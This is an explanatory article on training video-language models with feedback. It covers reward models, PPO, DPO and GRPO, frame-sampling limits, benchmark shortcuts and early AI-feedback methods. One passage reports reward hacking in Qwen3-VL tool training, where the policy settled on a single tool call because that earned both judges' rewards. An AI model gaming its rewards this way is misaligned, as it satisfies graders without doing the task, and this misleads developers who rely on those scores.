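# Reinforcement learning from feedback for video-language models: reward designs, reward benchmarks and what the training achieves

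## How video-language models are trained with feedback

A video-language model takes video frames and a written question or instruction and produces text, such as an answer, a caption, or the start and end time of an event. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Then they collect several answers to the same question, grade them, and adjust the model to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The grade may come from a person, another AI model, or a short program that compares the answer with a known one. This second phase is usually called reinforcement learning from feedback, although one of its most common methods, direct preference optimization, is not strictly reinforcement learning.

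In all of this work, the video is part of the prompt and the response is text. Scoring generated video and scoring robot behaviour are different tasks from this. *VideoGen-RewardBench* supplies 26,500 labelled pairs of clips for scoring generated video, and Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) score robot behaviour in *SOLE-R1*.

### From video to tokens

A language model reads tokens, vectors of numbers that normally stand for words or pieces of words, so the video has to become tokens as well. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives the conversion in one line:

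$$Z = \Pi(E(U(F)))$$

Here $F$ is the set of frames taken from the video. The patch embedding $U$ cuts the frames into small squares and turns each square into a vector. The vision encoder $E$ computes features that describe what the squares show, and the projector $\Pi$, usually a small network, maps those features into the space where the language model represents words. The result, $Z$, is a sequence of visual tokens.

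Frame sampling comes before any of this and discards most of the video. In *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for video models, the default pipeline samples two frames per second and keeps at most 128, a limit that a 64-second clip reaches. In a ten-minute video, 128 evenly spaced frames are almost five seconds apart.

The cap exists because video produces so many tokens. The encoder in *VidToC* (2026) takes frames of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens per frame. At that rate, 128 frames produce 32,768 tokens, before counting the question. Models therefore compress the visual input. *TimeLens* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba on which much of this research builds, merges every two consecutive frames at the patch embedding. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that both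 Qwen2.5-VL and its successor, Qwen3-VL, also merge each 2 × 2 block of features into one token.

The model's input must also indicate when each frame occurred. Qwen2.5-VL encoded this in the tokens' position numbers, which grew large and sparse in long videos. Qwen3-VL instead puts a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.

The language model then receives one long sequence: the visual tokens, the tokens of the question, and whatever it has generated so far. From these it computes a probability for every possible next token, as *MultiToP* (2026) sets out, and the chosen token joins the sequence for the next step. Write $V$ for the video, $q$ for the question, $x = (V, q)$ for the whole prompt and $y$ for the response. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities:

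$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the model. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, a rule for choosing responses. Everything below is a way of changing $\theta$.

### Imitation first

Qwen3-VL is a full-scale example of the usual training sequence. Pretraining updates only the projector for about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model for roughly 2.1 trillion more. The model is then fine-tuned with supervision on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only. After that, it goes through distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's outputs (here using only text), and finally reinforcement learning.

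Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $y^*$ is a model answer from a person or a stronger system and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the policy gives each token of the model answer a higher probability. Every token counts equally, and that is a drawback when a long explanation ends in a short verdict. Schroeder and colleagues added a reinforcement-learning stage for exactly this reason: the number they cared about made up a tiny part of each response, so imitation taught it only weakly.

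A model trained by imitation copies the reasoning patterns in its dataset and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, another limit that Tang, Bi and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey *Video-LMM Post-Training*. They say fine-tuning on worked reasoning has become a "cold start", a warm-up on thousands of curated examples that teaches the output format and keeps later reinforcement learning stable.

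### Where the feedback comes from

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish human feedback, AI feedback and rule-based rewards. People can judge qualities that no formula captures, such as whether an answer is helpful, but they are slow and they disagree. One preference dataset in the overview took 58 annotators and experts two months. An existing AI model can grade far more answers at far lower cost, but its errors and biases affect the grades. A rule, such as awarding 1 point if the chosen option matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, is transparent and nearly free. Such a verifiable reward is of little use when the task is to describe a scene.

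Large developers combine sources of feedback. For Qwen3-VL, rules grade the tasks with checkable answers, while two other Qwen models compare open-ended responses with a reference answer. The Qwen team uses rules because a policy can exploit ambiguities in a learned grader (reward hacking), and it uses models because a strict rule can reject a correct answer that is phrased unusually. Reward hacking occurred when the team trained the model to use image tools. Two AI judges rewarded correct answers and coherent reasoning, and early versions drifted towards a single tool call per task, however many the task required, because one was enough to earn both rewards. The team fixed this by adding a third reward for making about as many calls as the task needed.

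### Reward models

A reward model turns scattered judgements into a grader that can score any new response. Its training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The standard recipe assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the odds of preferring one response to another depend on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025) derives step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

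$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

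$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

If the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, the predicted preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a chosen response two points behind gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a particular video and question does not change it. If an answer about one video scores 5 and an answer about another scores 3, this therefore does not show that the first answer is better.

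A number is not the only possible output. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, sort reward models for video into three kinds:

- A **discriminative** reward model outputs a number directly. Typically it is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a score, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it.
- A **generative** reward model writes its verdict in words. Any capable video-language model can play this part if the prompt tells it how to judge, though some developers train specialised critics.
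- A **semi-scalar** reward model first writes a critique and then predicts a number from the prompt, the response and that critique.

Generative models, or judges, often see two responses side by side and pick one (pairwise judging), whereas a discriminative model scores each response alone (pointwise judging). Pairwise judging can suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt that includes an instruction to ignore the order.

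### PPO: maximise the score, stay close to home

With a reward model in hand, the aim is a policy whose responses score well. The common objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

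The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any the reward model was trained to score, and high scores for such responses are unreliable.

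Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. It samples a response, obtains its reward, and computes for each token an advantage $A$: how much better things turned out than expected. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, in deliberately small steps, by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

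where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth.

The resource-intensive part of PPO is estimating the expected reward, which serves as a baseline. PPO does this with a value model, another large network that predicts, token by token, the reward still to come. Training therefore uses four networks, since it also needs the policy, the reference and the reward model. Tang and colleagues found PPO uncommon in work on video compared with the two methods below. Memory is presumably one reason, because video prompts are so long.

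### DPO: learn from the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact: for any reward $r$, the policy $\pi_r$ that maximises the objective above multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

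where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solved for the reward, the equation makes $r(x,y)$ equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio on the left, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is practically impossible to compute, because it sums over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, here with the video and the question written out:

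$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid V, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid V, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid V, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid V, q)}\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference's. Training raises the first logarithm relative to the second, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on text models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

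The method takes little compute and is stable, but it can learn only from existing pairs. Because $V$ is the same in all four probabilities, the policy can lower the loss by learning which wording is preferred, without using the frames.

### GRPO: grade on a curve

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling and drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning in text. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

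$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The update uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with the KL penalty.

Take a multiple-choice question about a video and eight responses, two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.)

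*AVTime* (2026) trains a model to write timed captions of what happens in a video and its soundtrack. It samples eight candidates per video and normalises their rewards in this way. *Annotations as Rollouts* also samples eight, then adds the human annotation as a ninth so that the group always contains at least one good answer.

That addition addresses a weakness of the scheme. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The Qwen team therefore sampled 16 responses to each training question and discarded questions that no response answered correctly, along with those that had a pass rate above 90 percent. *TimeLens* reports a similar problem with Qwen3-VL. Applying further reinforcement learning directly to the model did not make it better at locating events in time, probably because it had already had such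 training and its responses had become too alike.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions that the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong. A lone correct response among eight receives an advantage of +2.65, while each of four correct responses receives only +1. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division, but points out that it loses the extra weight on questions that only one response in eight gets right, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

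### Filtering data and choosing among answers

Reward models can also be used outside the training loop, to rank sampled responses into pairs for DPO or to clean data. Before supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen team used reward models to score its question-answer pairs for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, with special attention to whether the answers accurately reflected the visual evidence.

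After training, the same reward model can also choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates $N$ responses and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest, with no change to the policy's parameters. If each response independently has a 25 percent chance of being correct, at least one of eight will be correct about 90 percent of the time ($1 - 0.75^8$). A perfect reward model would then select a correct response about 90 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one that picked at random.

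## Why a video is harder to reward than an image

To reward an answer correctly, a grader needs information about what the video showed. The policy and the judge receive only a sample of the video's frames, and the event in question may have happened between two of them. With a photograph, both receive the whole picture, though perhaps at reduced resolution. Videos also raise questions about order and duration, which images rarely do. The compute needed to process visual tokens, questions whose wording gives away the answer, and the expense of human labels are problems for images too, but they are larger for video.

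### Events between the frames

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, trained two reward models for video with a sampling rate of two frames per second, at most 180 frames, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens for the whole input. Any video up to 90 seconds long gets the full two frames per second. Beyond that length the frames spread out. If neighbouring frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart and an event lasting $d$ seconds begins at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame falls inside it is

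$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right)$$

In a ten-minute video, 180 evenly spaced frames are about 3.3 seconds apart, so a one-second event appears in a frame with a probability of 0.3. In an hour-long video, the gap is 20 seconds and the probability is 0.05. If three one-second events are scattered independently through the ten-minute video, all three appear in the sample less than 3 percent of the time ($0.3^3$), so counting them is mostly guesswork. Seeing which way something moved usually takes two frames, and at this spacing a one-second event never appears in more than one.

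Some judges receive far fewer frames. When Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge, its interface accepted only 16. If 16 frames are spread evenly over a ten-minute video, they are 37.5 seconds apart, and the chance that any of them shows a given one-second event is under 3 percent.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief event. For 300 of them, annotators timed every event needed for the answer, and 87.7 percent of these 609 events lasted a second or less. Reviewers then looked at the frames that various models had received. At one frame per second, the frames gave adequate evidence of only 42 to 44 percent of the events, compared with 90 to 97 percent at eight frames per second. The formula above is therefore optimistic, since a frame taken during an event may still fail to show it clearly.

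Missing an event is especially harmful when the policy and the judge sample frames by the same rule, because both miss the same event. Suppose the question is whether a goalkeeper touched the ball, and the touch falls between two sampled frames. The policy gives a confident answer, and the judge, which has no frame that could contradict it, can grade only its plausibility and wording. GRPO still turns those grades into advantages, and a panel of judges given the same frames would miss the touch too. An answer key catches false answers but also rewards lucky guesses, and without the decisive frame the policy can do little but guess. Wei and colleagues show a case in which GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, overlooked an event that decided the question and preferred the wrong response.

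Models also make errors when they receive the frames they need. At eight frames per second, reviewers for *Moment-Video* found that the frames given to four open models contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the model. The models answered only 21 to 32 percent of those questions correctly. People who watched the videos correctly answered 84 percent of a sample of 200 questions from the benchmark.

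### The cost of each judgement

A budget of 32,000 tokens spread over 180 frames leaves about 178 tokens per frame, before counting the question and the responses. That is too few for even a small uncompressed frame. A single image could use the entire budget, but with video, developers have to choose between sharper frames and more frames.

Whether sharper frames or denser sampling helps more depends on the question. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and, on part of that collection, varied resolution and frame rate for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model gained more from sharper frames on eleven benchmarks and from denser sampling on three, while on the rest the two gains differed by less than five percentage points. Sharper frames helped with slides and endoscopy footage, and denser sampling helped with brief events. No single setting is therefore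 good for a judge that grades answers to all kinds of questions.

The compute needed for judging also grows with the number of judgements. If GRPO samples eight responses to a question and a pointwise judge scores each with a full 32,000-token input, judging that one question takes 256,000 tokens. Comparing every pair of responses takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. Text and image tasks require just as many judgements, but their prompts are usually much shorter.

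Some of the work of processing a video needs to be done only once. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) describes a system that splits the frames of a long video among several processors, encodes them, and reuses the result for every response sampled to the same question. *VideoGym* (2026), a training environment for models that search long videos step by step, builds an index of each video and reuses it throughout training and evaluation. Generating the responses still takes most of the recurring time, with eight attempts at each of 128 questions between curriculum updates. A reward model cannot reuse the policy's features if it has a different vision encoder, and its language model has to process the visual tokens either way.

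### Answers that need one frame, or none

Two studies from 2022 raised the possibility that video benchmarks hardly tested video understanding. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* introduced an "atemporal probe", which picks one informative frame from a clip and passes it to an image-only model. On standard benchmarks of the time, this often did as well as the best video models. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* trained models on one random frame per clip, then combined several frames at test time. These models performed surprisingly well, even against models built to represent change over time.

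By 2026, the wording of the questions helped models answer without the video more than a single frame did. Song and colleagues tested up to 300 questions from each benchmark, giving a model progressively more information: the answer options, then the question, then other questions from the benchmark, then one frame or a set of captions, and finally shuffled frames. They counted a benchmark as broken once the model came within five points of the accuracy Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached with the full video. Thirty-five of the 115 benchmarks broke before the model received any visual input. Of the 78 that reached the single-frame test, only eight broke there, and the frame raised accuracy by a median of 3.3 points over the test without visual input.

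In newer benchmarks, a larger share of questions can be answered without any visual input. The share was 19 percent for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34 percent for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect this is because language models now write or polish many of the questions.

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such questions that can be answered without the video. One asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the correct option is that it becomes more colourful. Another asks where a person is pouring cooking oil. The correct option is the wok, and the others are the sink, the floor and the counter. The paper reports that 40 to 60 percent of questions in popular benchmarks can be answered from text alone, though that figure includes lucky guesses. On VideoMME, a widely used test with four options per question,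 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2 percent without the video. If some of its answers were random guesses among the four options, and all the others were correct, it still answered about 44 percent of the questions without guessing.

Adding frames can lower a model's score. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test about caring for people with dementia, six of twelve models scored highest with no frames. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every clinical safety question correctly without seeing any frames, presumably because general medical knowledge was enough.

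During training, a visual shortcut earns the same reward as careful viewing. *Watch Before You Answer* also covers Video-R1-260K, a popular training set of video and image questions, and GPT-5-mini answered 30.9 percent of it from text alone. Experiments in 2026 tested whether training on such data strengthens the shortcut. AI judges can have the same weakness. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied video models that repeatedly rank their own responses and learn from the ranking. When judging, these models often gave more weight to linguistic knowledge than to the video, and a bias towards longer responses could lead them to invent visual details in later ones.

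Language shortcuts were already a familiar problem in question answering about images. Video adds the single-frame shortcut, in which a model answers from one frame and ignores the others.

### A few frames get most of the attention

A frame can reach the model and still have little influence. As a language model generates text, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, added up these weights frame by frame and called the frame with the largest total the anchor frame:

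$$\kappa = \arg\max_i \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}_i} \mathrm{Softmax}_j\big(\bar z^{(l)}_{j}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_i$ is the set of visual tokens from frame $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers under study, and $\bar z^{(l)}_{j}$ is the raw attention score of token $j$ in layer $l$, averaged over attention heads and the positions of the text after the video. The softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. In Video-LLaVA, an older open model, the anchor received on average 74.6 percent of the attention to frames, compared with the 12.5 percent it would receive if attention were split evenly over eight frames.

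Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video concentrated on one frame because of its position in the sequence, not because it held the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced this anchor frame with an all-black picture before the vision encoder processed it, and ran each model again. The same position remained dominant, whether the input had 8 frames or 16.

More recent models showed a milder form of this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the last pair of frames and the first pair with meaningful content, so what the frames showed mattered to some extent. InternVL3.5-8B favoured frames near either end of the video and mostly passed over the middle.

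Attention alone does not show that a frame shaped the answer. In a second experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues hid the tokens of one frame from LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B while it answered questions from VideoHallucer, a benchmark that tests whether models invent video content. Hiding the anchor, the most attended frame, raised accuracy from 27.12 to 29.29 percent. Hiding a random frame lowered it to 26.61 percent, and hiding one particular non-anchor frame lowered it to 25.30 percent. These effects are small.

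Their remedy increases attention to all frames equally and adds more for the neglected ones. On two parts of VideoHallucer, both adjustments together raised Video-LLaVA's score from 21.26 to 43.22 percent. The uniform increase alone raised it to 37.59 percent. The extra attention to neglected frames alone raised it to only 28.59 percent, even though it spread attention more evenly than the uniform increase. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from more attention to the video as a whole, and less of it from a better balance between frames.

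A reward model built on the same kind of network could plausibly have the same tendency. It would then check a response mainly against one or two moments and be more likely to miss a false claim about the middle of the video.

### Order, duration and cause

A response can name every object and action in a video correctly and still misreport what happened. Liu, Liu and colleagues asked Video-LLaVA whether a man pours himself coffee before an old radio is seen on a counter. The model answered yes. Both scenes are in the video, but the coffee does not come first. A judge that only checks objects and actions against individual frames would accept that answer, and it would accept three events in any of their six possible orders. Causal claims are harder still to check, because the judge has to establish the order of events and then whether one caused the other.

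Sampling frames from a video leaves the start and end of an event uncertain, and therefore its duration. If frames are 3.3 seconds apart, an event visible in four consecutive frames may have lasted anywhere from 10 to almost 17 seconds, so the judge's frames are equally consistent with the answers "about ten seconds" and "about sixteen seconds".

In videos of everyday routines, a model can often get the order of events right by assuming the usual one. People normally cut food, cook it and then serve it, so that answer is correct for most cooking videos. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) sets out a test that rearranges segments of cooking videos so that, for example, serving comes before cooking. A model that still gives the usual order has relied on that assumption. When the usual order is correct, as it normally is in unedited videos,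 a reward based on an answer key cannot distinguish a model that followed the video from one that assumed the order.

Shuffling a video's frames often lowers a model's accuracy only slightly, in large part because many questions don't depend on the order of the frames. On 51 benchmarks in the *Video-Index* audit, models kept a median of 96 percent of their full-video accuracy when the frames were in random order. On the questions in *Moment-Video*, shuffling lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 27.3 to 19.4 percent overall and from 21.4 to 11.0 percent on counting, but barely changed it on questions about whether something happened at all.

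Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames across 41 combinations of model, training method and test. In 38 of them, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The test sets had roughly 100 to 300 questions, so a modest benefit from order could have gone undetected. They also point out that shuffled frames still contain physical clues to their original order, such as an egg that is whole in one frame and broken in another.

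*Time Blindness* (2025) used clips whose content emerges only from change over time, so single frames offer no clues. Three people identified more than 95 percent of the clips at 20 to 30 frames per second and none at one frame per second. GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored zero at every frame rate. Further training on 1,100 such videos left accuracy at zero.

A correct final answer may also rest on the wrong events. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) generated simple animations of a ball bouncing off walls, with the exact time of every contact known. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash for the number of bounces and the time of each. Raising the input from one frame per second to four increased the share of correct counts from 19.6 to 29.3 percent. But the match between reported and actual bounce times, on a scale where 100 percent is perfect, fell from 36.6 to 3.7 percent.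 Part of that fall may reflect trouble converting frame positions into seconds. In 28.3 percent of the videos with at least one bounce, the count was right but the list of events was poor, and a reward for the final count alone would have given these responses full marks.

### The price of human labels

An annotator can take in a photograph at a glance but has to watch a video. If 1,000 preference pairs each concern a different ten-minute video, watching every video once takes 167 hours, or 500 hours with three annotators per pair. Annotators also have to read the responses, which average more than 1,100 tokens each in the benchmark of Wei and colleagues. Measured annotation times would be more useful than these totals, which are calculated from running time. Skimming could lower them, while careful annotators will replay the brief moments on which an answer depends, which could raise them.

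Wei and colleagues name annotation cost as one reason large sets of video preferences are scarce. They used answer keys to label their training pairs, marking correct responses as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. For the benchmark, three people still reviewed every response to check that its reasoning supported its answer, and they dropped 350 of 2,450 pairs. Reusing existing image preferences costs less, but judges trained only on them do poorly on video.

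Human labels for hard questions can also be wrong. In the solvability study for *Moment-Video*, individual participants scored between 70 and 95 percent. Volunteers scored 55 percent on the 840 especially difficult questions that Song and colleagues selected for their benchmark, also called Video-Index.

### How much stronger models help

The best systems of 2026 do much better on those 840 questions. Given a fixed input of at most 512 frames, Claude Opus 5 answered 56.8 percent correctly, while the best of nine open models reached 19.0 percent. This gap somewhat overstates Claude's lead, because Song and colleagues used Qwen3-VL models to discard easy questions, which probably lowers the scores of similar open models, and used Claude Opus 5 to verify the answers. But Claude scored 19.8 points higher on matched questions when it had tools to choose which frames to inspect, and GPT-6 Astra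 reached 79.3 percent with such tools. A judge that accurate would catch many errors that the volunteers missed.

Longer inputs also help with sampling. At 600 frames, a ten-minute video has one frame per second, so every one-second event falls on a frame. Song and colleagues tested larger frame budgets on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Accuracy rose by five points or more on 18 of them, and on nine it was still rising at the 600-frame limit.

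Selective viewing may also reduce the number of tokens needed to process a video. Google's agentic video mode for Gemini resamples chosen parts of a video at a higher frame rate to find moments that one frame per second misses. In September 2026, PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reported that this uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens. The system still has to choose which parts to resample. Two frame-selection methods tested with *Moment-Video* captured fewer of the decisive events than evenly spaced frames did, and neither consistently improved accuracy. On Video-Index, the three leading agents all scored lower on videos longer than ten minutes.

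Stronger models make the wording problem worse. Without any video, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 53.3 percent of VideoMME correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2 percent. On VideoMMMU, a test based on expert-level subjects, the score rose from 52.7 to 61.1 percent. VideoMME was meant to exclude questions that the leading model at the time could answer without the video. Developers who filter training questions this way have to repeat the screening as models improve, or a growing share of their rewards will go to answers that don't depend on the video.

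## AI feedback with written captions in place of the video, 2024

Human preferences for video are expensive to collect, so in early 2024 two research groups trained video-language models without them. In both methods, an AI model chose the better answer with the help of a written description of the video. This approach made sense at the time because language models could compare text cheaply and fairly well, while video models' judgments were questionable. But a description includes only some of what a video shows.

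### VLM-RLAIF: a model that judges its own answers

*Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, February 2024) introduced VLM-RLAIF. One model answers the questions, describes the videos and judges the answers, and it is also the starting point for the reward model.

Training began with fine-tuning an open image-text model on 327,000 video questions with answers, starting with short answers and moving to long ones, using 50 frames per video. About 67,000 of these examples came from existing datasets that people had labelled, so the method used human answers but no human preferences.

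The fine-tuned model, VLM-SFT, then wrote two answers to each question. To help it choose between them, Ahn and colleagues cut the video into clips of up to 20 frames, had VLM-SFT describe each clip in detail, and joined the descriptions into a narrative. VLM-SFT received the video, the question, both answers and the narrative, and chose the better answer with a short explanation. The group trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting 40,000 preferences. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 100,000 examples, with the value model starting as a copy of the reward model.

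Accuracy rose from 67.2 to 76.4 percent on MSVD-QA, from 52.4 to 63.0 percent on MSRVTT-QA and from 44.1 to 57.3 percent on ActivityNet-QA. All three contain open-ended questions about short web videos, and a language model grades the responses against reference answers. On another test, which scores descriptions out of 5 for several qualities, correctness rose from 2.79 to 3.63 and temporal understanding from 2.28 to 3.23.

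The narratives account for a little less than half of the gains in correctness and temporal understanding. When VLM-SFT judged without a narrative, training raised correctness to 3.26 and temporal understanding to 2.78. Correctness reached 3.44 when the judge had a single description of the whole video, and 3.63 when it had descriptions of three separate clips.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the judge can depend on the narrative. The video is of a man lifting weights. In one answer he fails at 100 kg and walks away frustrated, and in the other he lifts 101 kg with confidence. In the narrative he succeeds at every lift, up to 101 kg. The judge correctly rejects the first answer because the video shows no struggle. But VLM-SFT wrote the narrative as well as both answers, so if it had also misread the last lift in the narrative, the judge would have had written support for the mistake.

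### LLaVA-Hound-DPO: captions from GPT-4V, scores from ChatGPT

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (April 2024), Zhang, Gui and colleagues had two stronger commercial models do the describing and the judging. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, captioned 900,000 videos. It accepted only still images, so it received a sequence of ten evenly spaced frames from each video. The resulting dataset, ShareGPTVideo, contains 450,000 videos from VIDAL, 400,000 from WebVid and 50,000 from ActivityNet.

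ChatGPT turned 80,000 of the captions into 240,000 questions with answers. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the captions, then fine-tuned it on these questions and answers and on image data. The fine-tuned model wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions, sampled at a high temperature so that they would differ. For each of the 120,000 answers, ChatGPT received the caption, the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and wrote a brief explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5.

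To make each preference pair, the group picked one answer at random from those scoring 3 or more and one from those scoring below 3. They dropped questions whose six answers all fell on the same side of that cutoff. About 17,000 pairs remained, and three passes of DPO over them took roughly 420 training steps.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the scoring at under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens. That looks too low, because $20 would buy about 13 million tokens, or 111 for each scored answer, and the scoring instructions alone are longer than that. The figure also leaves out the captions, which came from a model that cost $30 per million tokens. Even at several times $20, the scoring would still be very cheap compared with an earlier project on images, which paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences.

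Average accuracy on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, which uses animated GIFs, rose from 62.65 percent after fine-tuning to 70.75 percent after DPO. The DPO-trained model was better at writing answers than at choosing among them. On one test, its own answers reached 68.29 percent accuracy, but accuracy levelled off at about 62 percent when it picked the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model.

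### What a caption leaves out

Suppose a one-minute clip shows a waiter carrying a tray of glasses across a café. Halfway across, a glass tips over, and he sets it upright within a second. He then puts the tray on a table. Ten evenly spaced frames are six seconds apart, so the chance that any of them shows the tipping glass is one in six. Suppose none does, and the caption reads "A waiter carries a tray of glasses across a café and puts it on a table." ChatGPT writes a question from the caption, "What does the waiter do with the tray?", and the policy produces four answers. The scores below are invented to illustrate a strict judge, which marks down any addition to the caption, and a lenient judge, which does not.

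| Answer | True of the video? | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He crosses the café, rights a glass that tips over, and puts the tray on a table. | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| He crosses the café, drops a glass, and puts the tray on a table. | No | 2 | 4 |
| He crosses the café with every glass upright and puts the tray on a table. | No | 4 | 4 |
| He leaves the tray on the counter. | No | 1 | 1 |

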